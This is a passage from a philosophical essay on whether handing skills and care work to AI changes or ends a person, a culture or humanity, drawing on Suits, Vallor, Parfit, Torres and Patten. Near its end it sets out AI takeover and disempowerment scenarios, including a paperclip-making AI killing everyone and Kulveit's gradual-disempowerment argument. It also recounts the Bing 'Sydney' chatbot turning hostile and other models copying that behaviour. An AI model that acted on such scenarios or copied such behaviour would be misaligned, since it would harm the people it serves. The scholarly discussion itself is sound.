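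A new practice may also be developing alongside the old one. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a three-month project in which hobbyists had AI agents decompile a first-person shooter, aiming for an accurate and complete recreation. The account is mostly about how to organise the agents. That takes skill too, but a different skill from reading the game's code, which was much of the point for Street.

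### Chosen difficulty

Nobody ever needed to decompile a video game, so the hobbyists' trouble raises a doubt about an optimistic view of the town, in which people whose work is no longer needed can choose to take up difficult things.

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave this view its best-known defence in *The Grasshopper* (1978), which defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". As Hurka explains, a game has a goal that makes sense without it, such as getting a ball into a hole, and rules that forbid the easiest means, such as carrying the ball there by hand. The players must accept those rules willingly, because the rules make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing. In a passage from Suits's dialogue, reprinted in Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games*, a man on his way to a concert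 at C can't see why anyone would tell him to avoid B, unless they thought he was in the race.

Suits argued that if machines supplied everything people needed, games would be everyone's main pursuit and the highest good. One of his characters builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill. Hurka rejects the claim about the highest good but thinks playing a good game can be valuable in two ways. The game is difficult, which is good, and people who play it for its difficulty are also choosing a good thing for the property that makes it good. On this view, a fourth-generation amateur who made songs for the challenge could be doing something better than a great-grandmother who made them only because weddings required them. This is a strong defence of a town with many such amateurs, but the town described has none.

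But the great-grandmother's song was needed, and being needed may matter too. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which no practical purpose requires human effort. According to *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he thinks people there could still find excitement in sports and in climbing Everest, even though machines could put them on the summit. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* emphasises the book's less cheerful argument that much of what people think they value for its own sake loses its appeal once their effort no longer helps, and that even parenting comes into question if an AI nanny would raise the child better. The Independent reports that Bostrom thinks brain implants that could supply satisfaction without any activity pose a still greater challenge. Yorke (2018) objects to Suits's utopia for a different reason, which is that it requires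 a culture so different from ours that we can't imagine what playing games in it would be like.

Decompilation raises a more practical difficulty, since players have to be able to keep their rules. People still play chess decades after computers overtook the best players, and tournaments ban computer help. Decompilers had no common rule about AI, and Street thought one hobbyist could not enforce standards across hundreds of projects. A decompilation project can also be used up, because once somebody publishes a game's code, nobody else can be the first to work it out. Songs are more like chess in this respect, since a machine's wedding song doesn't stop anyone from making another.

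Caring for the old does not fit the model at all. Someone who tended a grandmother for the challenge, knowing the night attendant would do it better, would be treating her as an obstacle in a game. If something valuable is lost when people stop caring for one another, chosen difficulty can't replace it.

### Moral skill

Shannon Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, has an argument that fits care better, although she first applied it to soldiers whose weapons select their own targets. She calls the danger moral deskilling. Her argument has five steps:

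1. Virtue requires moral skill. An honest person has to know whom to tell the truth, when and in what way, and good intentions don't supply this knowledge.
2. People acquire moral skill only through repeated practice, learning from their mistakes and from people who are better at it. Vallor doubts that textbooks or simulations are enough.
3. Automating an activity takes away occasions for practice.
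4. People whose activities machines take over will therefore tend to have less moral skill, and so less virtue.
5. This is a loss even if the machines decide as well as people did, or better, because moral skill is valuable in itself.

The first two steps are plausible for something like consoling a widow, which few people do well the first time. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) restates Vallor's argument about robot carers and agrees that caring takes skill. A nurse must know what to do for a patient and how to do it in a comforting way, and the second comes from experience with patients.

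The third step depends on facts that are still uncertain. Vallor notes that computers have freed many workers from mindless tasks for more demanding ones, so a machine's effect on skill varies with how people use it. ANU's *TWCF Project Description*, an Australian research plan, says that the technology is too new to wait for long-term studies of moral skill, and proposes experiments to test the argument's empirical claims. The town's inhabitants have lost some occasions for moral learning, but they still marry, quarrel and argue in council, which gives them practice in patience and honesty.

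Children may be affected more than adults. Charles Ess distinguishes deskilling from "no-skilling", in which people never get the chance to acquire a skill. A doctor who finds fewer growths after working with AI has lost some skill but might recover it, whereas the fourth generation never had the skills of care and has nobody to learn them from.

Vallor supports the fifth step by comparing moral skill to handicraft. She thinks that it would be regrettable if no human could make beautiful and useful objects, even if machines made all we wanted, and that moral skill matters far more. A hedonist won't accept the first claim, so the comparison gives them no reason to accept the second. A better argument may come from what *Carebots and caregivers* (Vallor, 2011) calls the goods internal to caring practices, which carers stand to lose. A son who sits up with his mother finds out what frightens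 her and how to calm her, and becomes someone she can rely on. He would miss all of that if the night attendant sat up with her instead, even if she had a quiet night.

Vallor welcomes robot carers that take over exhausting tasks, as long as people still do enough of the caring to learn how to do it. *Rituals and Machines* argues that it is unfair to leave this balance to individuals, because social and cultural pressures influence their choices. The paper draws on Confucian rituals, shared customs that shape people's character by prescribing how to behave in particular relationships. The town could, for instance, have kept a custom that mourners receive only letters their neighbours have written themselves, however clumsy. It might also have slowed the drift, because nobody would have had to decide each time whether that one letter mattered.

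### Losses that were worth it

People have given up abilities before and been glad they did. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates says the god Theuth offered writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus answered that it would make people forgetful, because they would rely on external marks, and make them seem wise when they were not. He was probably right about memory, since few people can now recite a long epic. Yet hardly anyone would give up writing to get that ability back, and we know of his complaint only because Plato wrote it down. The decline of mental arithmetic since the pocket calculator is a more everyday example. If those losses were worth it, anyone who regrets the town's lost abilities has to explain why this case is different.

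Perfectionists can answer that the earlier losses freed people to do harder things. Writing let people build arguments too long to hold in memory, and longer chains of explanation have more value in Hurka's model. A calculator does the sums, but an engineer still has to decide what to calculate. Perfectionists can therefore judge a new loss by whether people put the saved effort into something at least as demanding. An engineer who uses AI to attempt designs that were previously out of reach passes this test, but nothing in the description of the town shows that its people do.

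Another answer is that people need some capacities in order to judge whether a trade was worth making. One version relies on MacIntyre's claim that only practitioners can judge a practice's internal goods. On this view, the fourth generation can't know what the town gave up because it has never made a song. But by the same standard, we couldn't say that writing was worth it, since hardly any literate person knows what it was like to hold the *Iliad* in memory.

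A narrower version is more convincing. To assess any trade, including one that would give up these abilities, people need to weigh reasons, notice that something has gone wrong and imagine an alternative. If the town lost these abilities by mistake, nobody there could discover the mistake. Vallor similarly argues that people who supervise automated cyber-defence are fit to overrule a decision only if they have practised making decisions of the same or a similar kind. The town's council is in much the same position when it chooses a system to look after the old.

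The council could ask another AI system for advice, but that advice would be harder to check than a surgeon's work. People already trust surgeons to do what they could not do themselves, and they can find out how many of a surgeon's other patients survived. There is no comparable record of whether a childhood or a way of mourning was good, and somebody has to decide what counts as success before anyone can check a system's results.

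Even so, this argument is a reason to preserve only a few capacities. The town needs good general judgement in everyone who votes, and first-hand knowledge of teaching and nursing in enough people to advise the rest. A dozen experienced carers might be enough. The argument gives no reason for everybody to be able to make a song, and a town full of keen mountaineers could reasonably decide that they don't need that ability.

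## When is a changed person, or a changed humanity, still the same one?

A town that gives up songs for mountains has swapped one ability for another. Some people would go further and say that by the fourth generation something has ended, as a person or a species can end. Philosophers have mostly worked out what such a claim could mean by thinking about individual people.

In January, a singer in the one-year town makes songs, writes to bereaved neighbours and sits up at night with her mother. By December she can do none of this and does not mind. Her friends might say that she is no longer the same person. They could mean this figuratively, or as something closer to saying that she has died.

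### What matters in survival

The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Later selves and moral principles*, compared the survival of a person to the survival of a nation. The Norman Conquest weakened the ties between England before and after it. Someone who knows exactly how far it weakened them learns nothing more by asking whether the nation survived. Parfit thought the same was true of persons. His Complex View holds that a person's identity over time consists of bodily and psychological ties, which come in degrees. The opposing Simple View holds that identity is a further fact beyond these ties, and that any future person must be either entirely me or entirely someone else.

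The psychological ties are direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, an intention and the later action, or two expressions of a lasting character trait. Connectedness is the number and strength of the direct links between two times. Continuity is an unbroken chain of such links. A woman who can't remember a certain day in her childhood has no direct memory link to it, but she has continuity of memory if every day since she has remembered the day before. Parfit compares this to family, where a distant cousin is as truly a relative as a sister is, but a less close one.

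The two relations can come far apart. Suppose that 80% of a person's direct links survive each step, that new ones replace those that are lost, and that every link is equally likely to go. The share of the original links that remains after n steps is then

connectedness = 0.8ⁿ

About 33% of the original links remain after five steps and 11% after ten. The chain never breaks, because each stage still shares 80% of its links with the one before. Parfit later proposed, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that a chain needs at least half the usual number of links from day to day. If we use half as the threshold here, each single step meets it, but four steps together do not, because only 41% of the links remain. But if A is the same person as B, and B the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Those who define identity psychologically therefore rely on the chain rather than on the number of links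 two stages share directly.

The figures also depend on every link being equally fragile. Suppose instead that half of the singer's links, such as her love for her mother and her sense of humour, are permanent, while only 60% of the others survive each step. The first step still preserves 80% of all her links, but 54% remain after five steps and slightly over 50% after ten. Measuring how much people change in one year therefore isn't enough to predict how much of them will be left after ten.

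Parfit's most disputed claim is that these relations, not identity, are what matters in survival. In his best-known argument for it, he imagines surgeons transplanting each half of a woman's brain into a new body. Both of the people who wake up remember her life and share her character. They are two people, so they can't both be her, and neither has a better claim to be. Strictly speaking, then, she has ceased to exist. Yet if only one half had survived, most people would say that she had lived through the operation. It would be odd if the survival of the other half as well made the outcome as bad for her as death.

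Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same puzzle. Some people hope to live on as computer copies of their minds. If there were one copy in France and another in China, each with an equal claim to be you, you would be in two places at once. Torres thinks this makes no sense and concludes that an uploaded mind would not be you, however much it resembled you. Parfit could accept that neither copy is you and still deny that uploading is as bad as dying.

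### Whether a great change is as bad as death

Parfit's own examples suggest that losing one's values can be something like a death. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she could reasonably regard her husband as a later self of the young man she married, and refuse out of loyalty to that young man.

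Parfit also quotes Proust, who writes that the dread of losing our friends grows worse when we foresee that we will one day not even feel the loss. Similarly, nobody in the town misses the old abilities, but the December singer's indifference does not comfort the January singer and may be part of what she fears.

Jeff McMahan's account of time-relative interests offers a way to assess how bad such a change is for the person who faces it. He defends the account in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*. It holds that the strength of someone's present interest in a future good depends on how large the good is and how strongly the person is now linked to the self who would enjoy it. These links include memory, character, belief and desire, and must rest on the continuity of the brain. *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) explains what the account implies about the start of life.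 It implies that death does not harm an early embryo, which has no psychology and therefore no links to the adult it might become, and that death harms a newborn only slightly because its links are slight.

A simple version of the account multiplies the two factors:

strength of interest = size of the good × strength of the links

Suppose the rest of the singer's life would be worth 100 to her if she stayed as she is. If she died, she would lose all of that. If she changed so much that only 11% of her links survived, her present interest in an equally good life would be 11, so she would lose 89, which is nearly as bad as death. But the one-year town changes her much less. In December she still remembers her wedding, loves her mother and intends to vote in the spring. If she keeps 90% of her links, she loses 10, and a later life worth 112 would more than make up for it. The fourth generation's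 longer and more contented lives might be that much better.

This calculation describes only the January singer's stake in the future. The December singer cares fully about her own life, and anyone evaluating the whole year has to count her too. It is unclear how to add up the interests that one person has at different times, and *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* takes its title from this puzzle. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie notes that McMahan himself has serious concerns about how much moral weight such interests carry, although McMahan remains committed to them.

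People who think that identity itself matters have a strong reply from Bernard Williams. Suppose someone tells the singer that she will be tortured tomorrow, then adds that she will first lose her memories and her character. Few people would find this reassuring. If only psychological links mattered, her fear should shrink as those links disappeared, but it seems natural for her to think that she will be the one in pain.

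Parfit has an answer to the Simple View. We can imagine a series of cases in which the singer's links to a future person hold to every possible degree. If identity must hold completely or not at all, then somewhere in the series one trivial difference decides whether the pain is hers or a stranger's. This is possible but hard to believe. Sauchelli's *Introduction to Part Three* explains that Parfit used the idea that identity can hold by degrees to argue against the theory that a rational person aims only to make her own life go as well as possible.

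Both reactions may be right about different things. The singer can reasonably fear pain that will come after most of her links have gone, because feeling pain requires very little of a person's psychology. Caring about funeral songs requires much more, so that part of her can end while she lives on. A great change can therefore be a serious loss, but it seems less bad than death, because she can still suffer, enjoy things and keep her mother company.

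### Small steps

One might try to rule out any such loss by pointing out that the change is gradual:

1. On 1 January the singer is herself.
2. If she is herself on one day, a single day's change can't make her someone else by the next.
3. So she is herself on 31 December, and would be after any amount of change that came in daily steps.

This is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, we can repeat the step to "prove" that a single grain is a heap. We can also run the argument backwards. If one grain is not a heap, and adding a grain never makes one, then a million grains are not a heap either. Because the same reasoning supports two contradictory conclusions equally well, it gives us no reason to believe either.

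Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in this reasoning. Some think there is a sharp boundary which nobody can locate. Others think each step in the argument is only almost true, and that the small errors add up. On either view, a series of changes can be harmful even if each change seems harmless.

If only continuity matters, the argument that a person survives any series of small changes is sound, because each change adds a link to an unbroken chain. If connectedness matters too, the argument fails, because each change removes some of the original memories, aims or traits. If only continuity mattered, a person would survive as fully in a later self who shared none of these with her as in herself tomorrow morning, which few people believe. Ships raise the same problem. If carpenters replace a ship's planks one at a time, it stays afloat after every repair, but eventually none of the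 original timber is left. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, mentions ships as Hobbes's example of a complex thing that persists.

The argument's failure doesn't prove that the singer no longer exists, either. It only means that we have to judge by the total change rather than the size of each step. Whether it is rational to take each step is a separate question, which philosophers discuss through the puzzle of the self-torturer.

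### What speed can change

The original town and the one-year town end up with the same way of life. The slow change goes further in one respect, since the December singer remembers January, while nobody in the fourth generation remembers the first. But the slow change happens mostly as one generation replaces another, rather than within anyone's life. A girl who never learns to compose loses no part of herself, and neither does an old man who composes until he dies. On the time-relative interests account, the singer in the one-year town therefore has a complaint that hardly anyone in the original town has.

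Slow change also gives people time to adjust. A wedding singer who sees that she will soon be out of work might finish the songs she had planned and then take up something else. Carrying out an earlier intention is one of the direct links between a person at different times, so finishing the songs preserves some of the connectedness that a sudden change would destroy.

Slower change also lets people object while they still care. In the original town there are elections between the steps, so a first-generation voter who loves the old songs can try to save them. In the one-year town, an election in December comes too late, because by then nobody minds. Slower change also gives old people time to pass things on. A grandmother can teach a child three songs and explain which funerals they were for, and each song links the generations even if the child never makes a new one.

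These advantages depend on people noticing the change, which is harder when it is slow. People in the original town never objected over four generations. Each generation may treat the town it grew up in as normal and object only to what has changed since.

### What "humanity" can mean

When a change ends with different people from those it began with, the question is whether something larger has survived, such as a culture or humanity as a whole, rather than any individual. The continuity of a culture raises problems of its own.

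Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* surveys what philosophers mean by the word. The simplest meaning is all living human beings, so humanity ends when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. Some philosophers mean something that outlasts its individual members. Johann Frick imagines a series of generations that each start from scratch, unaware that any came before. He thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. Others define humanity by capacities such as intelligence or moral agency. Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent that we give rise to, so humanity in these broad senses could continue without any humans.

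Finneron-Burns tests the meanings on four cases.

| Case | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Last Man Standing | A few people survive a catastrophe, perhaps one man and one woman, and can't rebuild the population | Flourishing and progress |
| The Stupid Virus | A virus removes everyone's ability to reason | Reason |
| Hell on Earth | Everyone lives a wretched life | Flourishing |
| Replacement by machines | Uploaded minds or conscious AI systems continue science and art after humans have gone | Human bodies |

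She herself defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, by which it ends in all four cases. Many philosophers would object to including bodies, since the machines could do everything that people do. She replies that it may matter to us that our own kind does these things, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe. This reply is close to treating love of humanity as a reason to preserve it.

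She also mentions a version of the virus case, similar to the town, where people depend so much on technology that they lose their intelligence and can no longer use complex language, make art or discover anything. The town's fourth generation can't make songs, but its members still talk and reason with one another, have human bodies and say they are flourishing. They seem to meet her definition, unless "culture" covers only what people create for themselves, in which case they have lost part of one component.

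Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity leaves unclear how much reason or culture has to remain, so it is no more precise than the rival definition she criticizes for vagueness. The rival defines humanity as all living humans, and she objects that this leaves unclear how many are needed. She compares this to asking how many grains make a heap, and concludes that the definition lacks much useful meaning. But "heap" is a useful word even though its boundary is vague.

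Hell on Earth raises a different difficulty. Billions of people could be living under a cruel world government, and by her definition humanity would already have ended. It seems more natural to say that humanity still exists and is suffering terribly. She considers a distinction that would allow this, between flourishing as part of what humanity is and flourishing as what makes humanity valuable. On the second view, one can say that a change has made things much worse without saying that humanity is gone.

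### Kinds of extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres has classified extinctions instead. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, counts at least six kinds and describes three:

- **Terminal extinction** occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- **Final extinction** occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors.
- **Normative extinction** occurs if we have successors, but they lack some attribute or capacity that they ought to have.

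Torres illustrates these with an AI system that kills everyone to turn their atoms into paperclips. This would be terminal extinction but not final extinction, because the system would be our successor. If the system only made paperclips, this would also be normative extinction. Being succeeded by machines that behaved exactly as we do but had no conscious experience would be normative extinction too, since many people think that a world without consciousness contains nothing of value. In Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres also uses "phyletic extinction" for the case in which *Homo sapiens* turns into a new posthuman species.

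In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) uses these distinctions to criticize many people who warn about extinction, arguing that they would not mind if *Homo sapiens* disappeared, as long as the right successors replaced it. Torres points out that two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction and want opposite things.

The members of the fourth generation are *Homo sapiens* and so are their children, so they have not suffered terminal, final or phyletic extinction. Only normative extinction could apply. A first-generation singer who thought that people ought to be able to make their own songs might say that the town's true successors never arrived. But almost any generation could say this of a later one, as Thamus could have said it of everyone who learned to read and stopped memorising poems. Under the definition, each speaker decides what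 successors ought to have, so anyone who applies the term to the fourth generation still has to show that the missing ability matters that much. Consciousness is a much stronger candidate for something successors ought to have, because without it there may be nobody for whom anything can be good or bad.

The replaced town, where newcomers take over from the dead, is not a case of human extinction either, since the newcomers are human. Even if the whole world were replaced this way, the newcomers would fit Finneron-Burns's definition as well as the fourth generation does, because both have the same bodies, reason, culture and flourishing. Her definition therefore can't explain why the replaced town seems so much worse.

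Part of the explanation is that people die in the replaced town. The rest may be that the chain between generations breaks. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which can last only if new trees replace those that die. The original town is like a forest whose new trees grow from the seeds of the old ones. Its fourth generation has parents who knew the third generation's parents, and may still tell stories about a great-grandmother who sang. The replaced town is like an unrelated forest growing where the old one died. The newcomers resemble the fourth generation perfectly, but they have no link to the dead, whom nobody in the town remembers and whose intentions nobody carries out.

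### The case against calling it extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines its terms more strictly. It limits human extinction to the disappearance of every member of *Homo sapiens*, and treats permanent human disempowerment as a separate outcome that is possible even if people survive and prosper. Disempowerment in this sense requires humanity to permanently lose its influence over where civilisation is going and any realistic way of regaining it. The town still elects a council that chooses its AI systems, so even this milder description does not clearly apply on the facts given.

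One reason to prefer the stricter vocabulary is that calling the change "extinction" would not settle how bad it is. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Torres broadly accepts an "equivalence view", on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that the process involves. The original town's change causes no deaths and little suffering, so someone who holds such a view would have little objection to it even if it were extinction. The deaths in the replaced town would be bad whether or not we called the replacement extinction.

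On further-loss views, being extinct is bad too, because of what the world would lack. Torres quotes Samuel Scheffler's list of things that would disappear with us, which includes singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations, jokes and acts of kindness. The fourth generation has kept nearly all of these, although nobody in the town could have made the songs it sings and dances to at weddings. Someone with a further-loss view can count the end of song-making as the same type of loss, but it is a small part of what extinction would take away.

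Extinction is also permanent, whereas the fifth generation might learn to compose. Learning would be harder without teachers, but nothing in the children's nature prevents it. Even the concept of normative extinction is hard to apply to people whose grandchildren could acquire whatever they lack.

The most serious objection concerns the people the word describes. They love one another and have plans for next year, and it would be a catastrophe if the whole fourth generation died tomorrow. Finneron-Burns points out that those who value humanity only for its achievements should not think the Stupid Virus any better than extinction, since the achievements end in both cases. Applied to the town, this reasoning would mean that humanity would lose nothing more if the fourth generation died, because it had already gone. That can't be right, and any description of the town has to allow for the further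 loss.

The word fits better the further the change goes. If our successors felt nothing, or could no longer respond to reasons at all, the future might have almost no value, even if they looked like us and kept our names.

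## When has a culture changed, and when has it been lost?

The original town keeps the chain between generations that the replaced town breaks, but it may still have lost its culture, depending on what a culture is. If a culture is a set of beliefs and practices, the town's culture ended when people stopped making songs. But by that standard a culture ends whenever its members revise anything, even if they only abolish a cruel punishment. If a culture is not such a set, nothing seems to count as losing one, because people always have some beliefs and practices.

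### The dilemma of essentialism

Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, calls this problem the dilemma of essentialism. Essentialism is the view that every culture has defining traits, which all its members and nobody else have. Patten, a political theorist, wants to defend policies that protect minority cultures, and critics argue that the defence fails whether or not essentialism is true. If it is true, few of the groups that people call cultures qualify, and if it is false, nobody can tell whether a policy has preserved a culture.

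Suitable traits are hard to find because members of any large group disagree with one another and agree with many outsiders. Requiring only a certain number of beliefs from a longer list doesn't help, because a high number excludes many members and a low number includes many outsiders. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz looked instead to public meanings, such as what a wink means in a given place, whatever the winker believes. But people dispute public meanings too. One family in the town might have understood a funeral song as praise for the dead, and another as a prayer.

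Essentialism also has unpleasant moral consequences. A government that protects a culture's supposed core beliefs may oppress members who reject them. And if some of those beliefs are illiberal, then on this view reformers can't change them without destroying the culture.

Scheffler (2009) argues in *Immigration and the significance of culture* that cultures are always changing. Immigration changes both the newcomers and the host country, and Scheffler thinks it is a mistake to try to prevent this by preserving either culture as it was. In his view, the host country has no general right to restrict immigrants to protect its national culture, and immigrants have no general right to be spared the pressure to change. People may legitimately preserve a tradition by extending it creatively, which changes it.

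This is a good argument against treating all change as loss, but a culture can still be lost, just as a river can dry up even though its water is always changing.

Jeffers (2015), in *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, defends people who keep up a practice so that their cultural group will continue to exist. He considers this permissible and even praiseworthy, and sometimes obligatory as part of resisting colonialism and racism. He also answers charges from Scheffler and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron that such efforts are incoherent or inauthentic. The charge of inauthenticity is understandable, since a woman in the town who wrote to a widow only to keep letter-writing alive would have missed the point of a condolence letter. But she could also want to comfort the widow, and most people who keep up a custom probably have similarly mixed motives. Jeffers's defence doesn't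 settle what has to continue for the group's culture to survive.

### Why choice is the wrong test

The philosopher Will Kymlicka suggested that a culture's character may rightly change through its members' own choices, but that outsiders' choices should not threaten its survival. Patten considers a test based on this idea, under which a culture continues if its members chose the change and ends if outsiders imposed it. By this test, the town that voted would have kept its culture, because the first generation chose the change.

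Patten rejects the test because of a case that John Terborgh described. Misael, a Machiguenga man from a remote part of the Peruvian Amazon, was a legendary archer in his home village. He moved his family to Boca Manu, an ethnically mixed river port where few people need an archer. He took menial work there and put up with being treated as a second-class citizen because the school was better than the missionaries' school at home. Nothing in Terborgh's account suggests that poverty or oppression drove him out. If enough families make the same choice, Machiguenga culture will disappear within a generation or two as a result of its own members' choices.

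Terborgh thought Machiguenga culture was being lost because Misael's children would speak Spanish, could not shoot as he did and would no longer think like Machiguenga. Yu and Shepard replied that the Machiguenga had always been changing, through contact with the Incas, the Spanish, missionaries, and rubber and oil companies. Terborgh answered that those changes were incremental, whereas this one was fundamental. Patten agrees that the culture is in danger but disagrees with Terborgh's reason, since a culture might survive even a fundamental change in how its members think and live.

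### Control of socialization

What matters in Misael's case, Patten argues, is who will bring up the children. In the village, they would have grown up among Machiguenga speakers and gone to school with other Machiguenga children. In Boca Manu, most of their teachers, classmates and later employers will be outsiders. Patten's social lineage account turns this into a general test:

1. Find the settings that form newcomers' beliefs and values. The newcomers may be children or immigrants, and the settings include families, schools, workplaces, the media and the language itself.
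2. For each setting, check whether members of the culture hold most positions of authority, and whether most of the other participants are members or have already begun to become members elsewhere, for instance at home.
3. To the extent that members control these settings, the newcomers' culture continues the old one, whatever the newcomers come to believe.
4. If members no longer control the upbringing of any new group, the culture is lost, whether they gave up control or someone took it from them.

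Quebec's Quiet Revolution passes this test. French-speaking Quebec changed greatly in the 1950s and 1960s, and the Catholic Church lost much of its hold on schools, hospitals and private life. But the generation that made these changes had grown up mainly among French-speaking Quebecers, and it raised the next one. On Patten's account, Quebec's culture changed but was not lost.

Patten compares cultures to species, which many biologists define by lineage because no set of traits is shared by every member of a species and found only in that species. Lineages can branch. By 1800, the cultures of France and French Canada both continued the French culture of 1600, but they were no longer the same culture. Following Parfit's work on persons, Patten concludes that a culture can continue an earlier one without being identical to it.

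Patten accepts that, under this account, a culture may continue but lose the things people loved about it. Even if Machiguenga culture survives, the rituals that matter most to Misael may not, though they have a better chance in a village that Machiguenga people run than in Boca Manu. Patten gives two other reasons to care about continuity. People whose culture disappears may face discrimination in the dominant one, or lack the language and skills to do well in it. Many people are also simply attached to the culture that formed them.

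### Booth's objections

In *Maîtres Chez Nous* ("masters in our own house"), Booth (2013) argues that the account does not escape essentialism, satisfy liberal principles or support the claims of peoples whom a larger state absorbed against their will. Patten (2013) replied in the same journal with *Cultural Preservation and Liberal Values*, which sets out each objection before answering it.

Booth first objects that the test is circular. To find out whether members of a culture control a school, we must already know who the members are, which seems to require a list of shared traits. Patten answers that upbringing makes people members. Nobody regards a Somali family as American before they move to the United States, but school, work and television there gradually make them American. A new culture begins when a group undergoes strong formative influences that outsiders do not.

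This answer avoids the circularity but leaves the boundaries between cultures vague. Families and counties also have formative influences of their own, and Patten says that whether these are distinctive enough to make a separate culture depends partly on why we are asking. Someone could reasonably deny that the town ever had a culture distinct from the surrounding country's.

Booth also doubts that continuity is worth much, because an authoritarian elite might preserve a culture that nobody should want by controlling how everyone grows up. Patten replies that continuity is one consideration among several, and that a liberal state may weaken such an elite's control. But even an illiberal culture includes a language, a cuisine and everyday customs that its members can have good reason to value.

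The last objection, from Booth, is that the settlers of New France lost control when British forces defeated the French at Quebec in 1759. Patten's test should therefore imply that their culture ended then, which would weaken the claims that Quebecers make today. Patten replies that government is only one setting among many, and that the British made no determined attempt to assimilate the settlers, who kept control of much of their family life, language and religion. This reply is convincing, but it makes the test harder to apply, because a culture can lose control of some settings and still continue, and Patten gives no rule for how many it can lose.

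### Who brings up the town's children?

Parents in the town still raise their children at home. In one sense the town also controls its schools, because the council chooses the AI tutors. But members of its culture no longer do the teaching.

The other pupils matter too. Patten compares two diplomats' children, one at a local school and one at a private school full of other diplomats' children, and thinks the child at the local school learns more of the local culture. By the same reasoning, a class of local children with an AI tutor would still pass on some of the town's culture, at least in the playground. A child alone with a chatbot has no classmates to learn from, so on Patten's account private conversation with AI is a more serious matter than AI in the classroom.

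Such conversations are already common. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey, reported in November 2026, of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports a similar share from an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of those with a companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. That comparison is easy to meet, since most teenagers have a relative they would rather not confide in.

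The Gallup figures don't suggest that AI has displaced other people. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and they generally rated these friendships as their strongest. In the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, nearly half had used AI no more than a few times in the past month, while in Brazil almost 40% used it every day. In most countries, people with AI companions were more likely to rate the relationship as middling than as good or bad. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gault quotes the researchers' warning that they can't tell which led to the other, or whether something else explains both.

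The figure for advice may matter more to Patten's test than the one for companionship. A 16-year-old who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend gets an answer that assumes some view of friendship, and that answer would once have come from an aunt or a priest. The survey did not measure how often people followed the advice or whom they would otherwise have asked. Its respondents were also at least 15, and had done much of their growing up before chatbots were widely available.

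Evidence about younger children is limited. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues of children who had robots at home. The robots could not speak but offered warmth and touch. The children bonded with them within days, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Such a bond doesn't pass on a culture by itself, but it could make children more willing to learn from a machine that also talks. Nobody yet knows whether such machines replace human carers in the long run.

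### Whether human writing is enough

One could answer that AI models learned what they know from human writing, so a child who learns from a chatbot is learning from people indirectly, as a child who reads a book does. Patten's own account gives this answer some support, because he allows that people can revive a culture with no living members by studying the language, texts and practices it left behind. If texts can pass on a culture in this way, perhaps a model trained on texts can too.

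The comparison is imperfect because people who revive a culture usually identify with it already and choose what to take from it. The town's children, by contrast, ask for help with fractions and absorb whatever manners and assumptions come with it.

It also matters whose writing the model learned from. A model trained on the whole internet may hold a great deal of information about human culture but very little about how this town buries its dead. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI suggestions moved Indian writers towards American style. Patten says that a local culture is being lost when processes shared by a wider population replace its own ways of forming people. By that standard, the town could lose its culture to a model trained only on human writing, much as Misael's children could lose theirs in a Spanish-speaking school where all the teachers were human.

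The companies that make the models also influence what the models pass on. *Why do we need social singularity?* calls early choices about training data, rules and governance "foundational imprints", because they can leave lasting traces in later models. For example, some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, and Elon Musk has promoted his company's chatbot Grok as "anti-woke". If people at these companies decide how a tutor answers, humans still control part of the children's upbringing, but those people aren't the town's parents and teachers. The town's own culture may therefore be lost even though human culture in general continues.

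Even this depends on human writing remaining the main source of training data, which may change if models are trained more and more on AI-written text. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself "Sydney" in early 2023 and was often emotional and sometimes hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became training material. Models from other companies later behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the episode shows how a pattern of behavior can pass from one model to another with people doing little more than sharing it.

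### Gradual disempowerment in culture

Kulveit and colleagues use such cases to explain how people could lose their influence over culture as a whole. Their argument treats ideas, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread, and goes roughly as follows:

1. Until now, every variant has needed people to adopt it and pass it on.
2. Variants that helped people, such as recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes, therefore often spread because the communities that had them did well.
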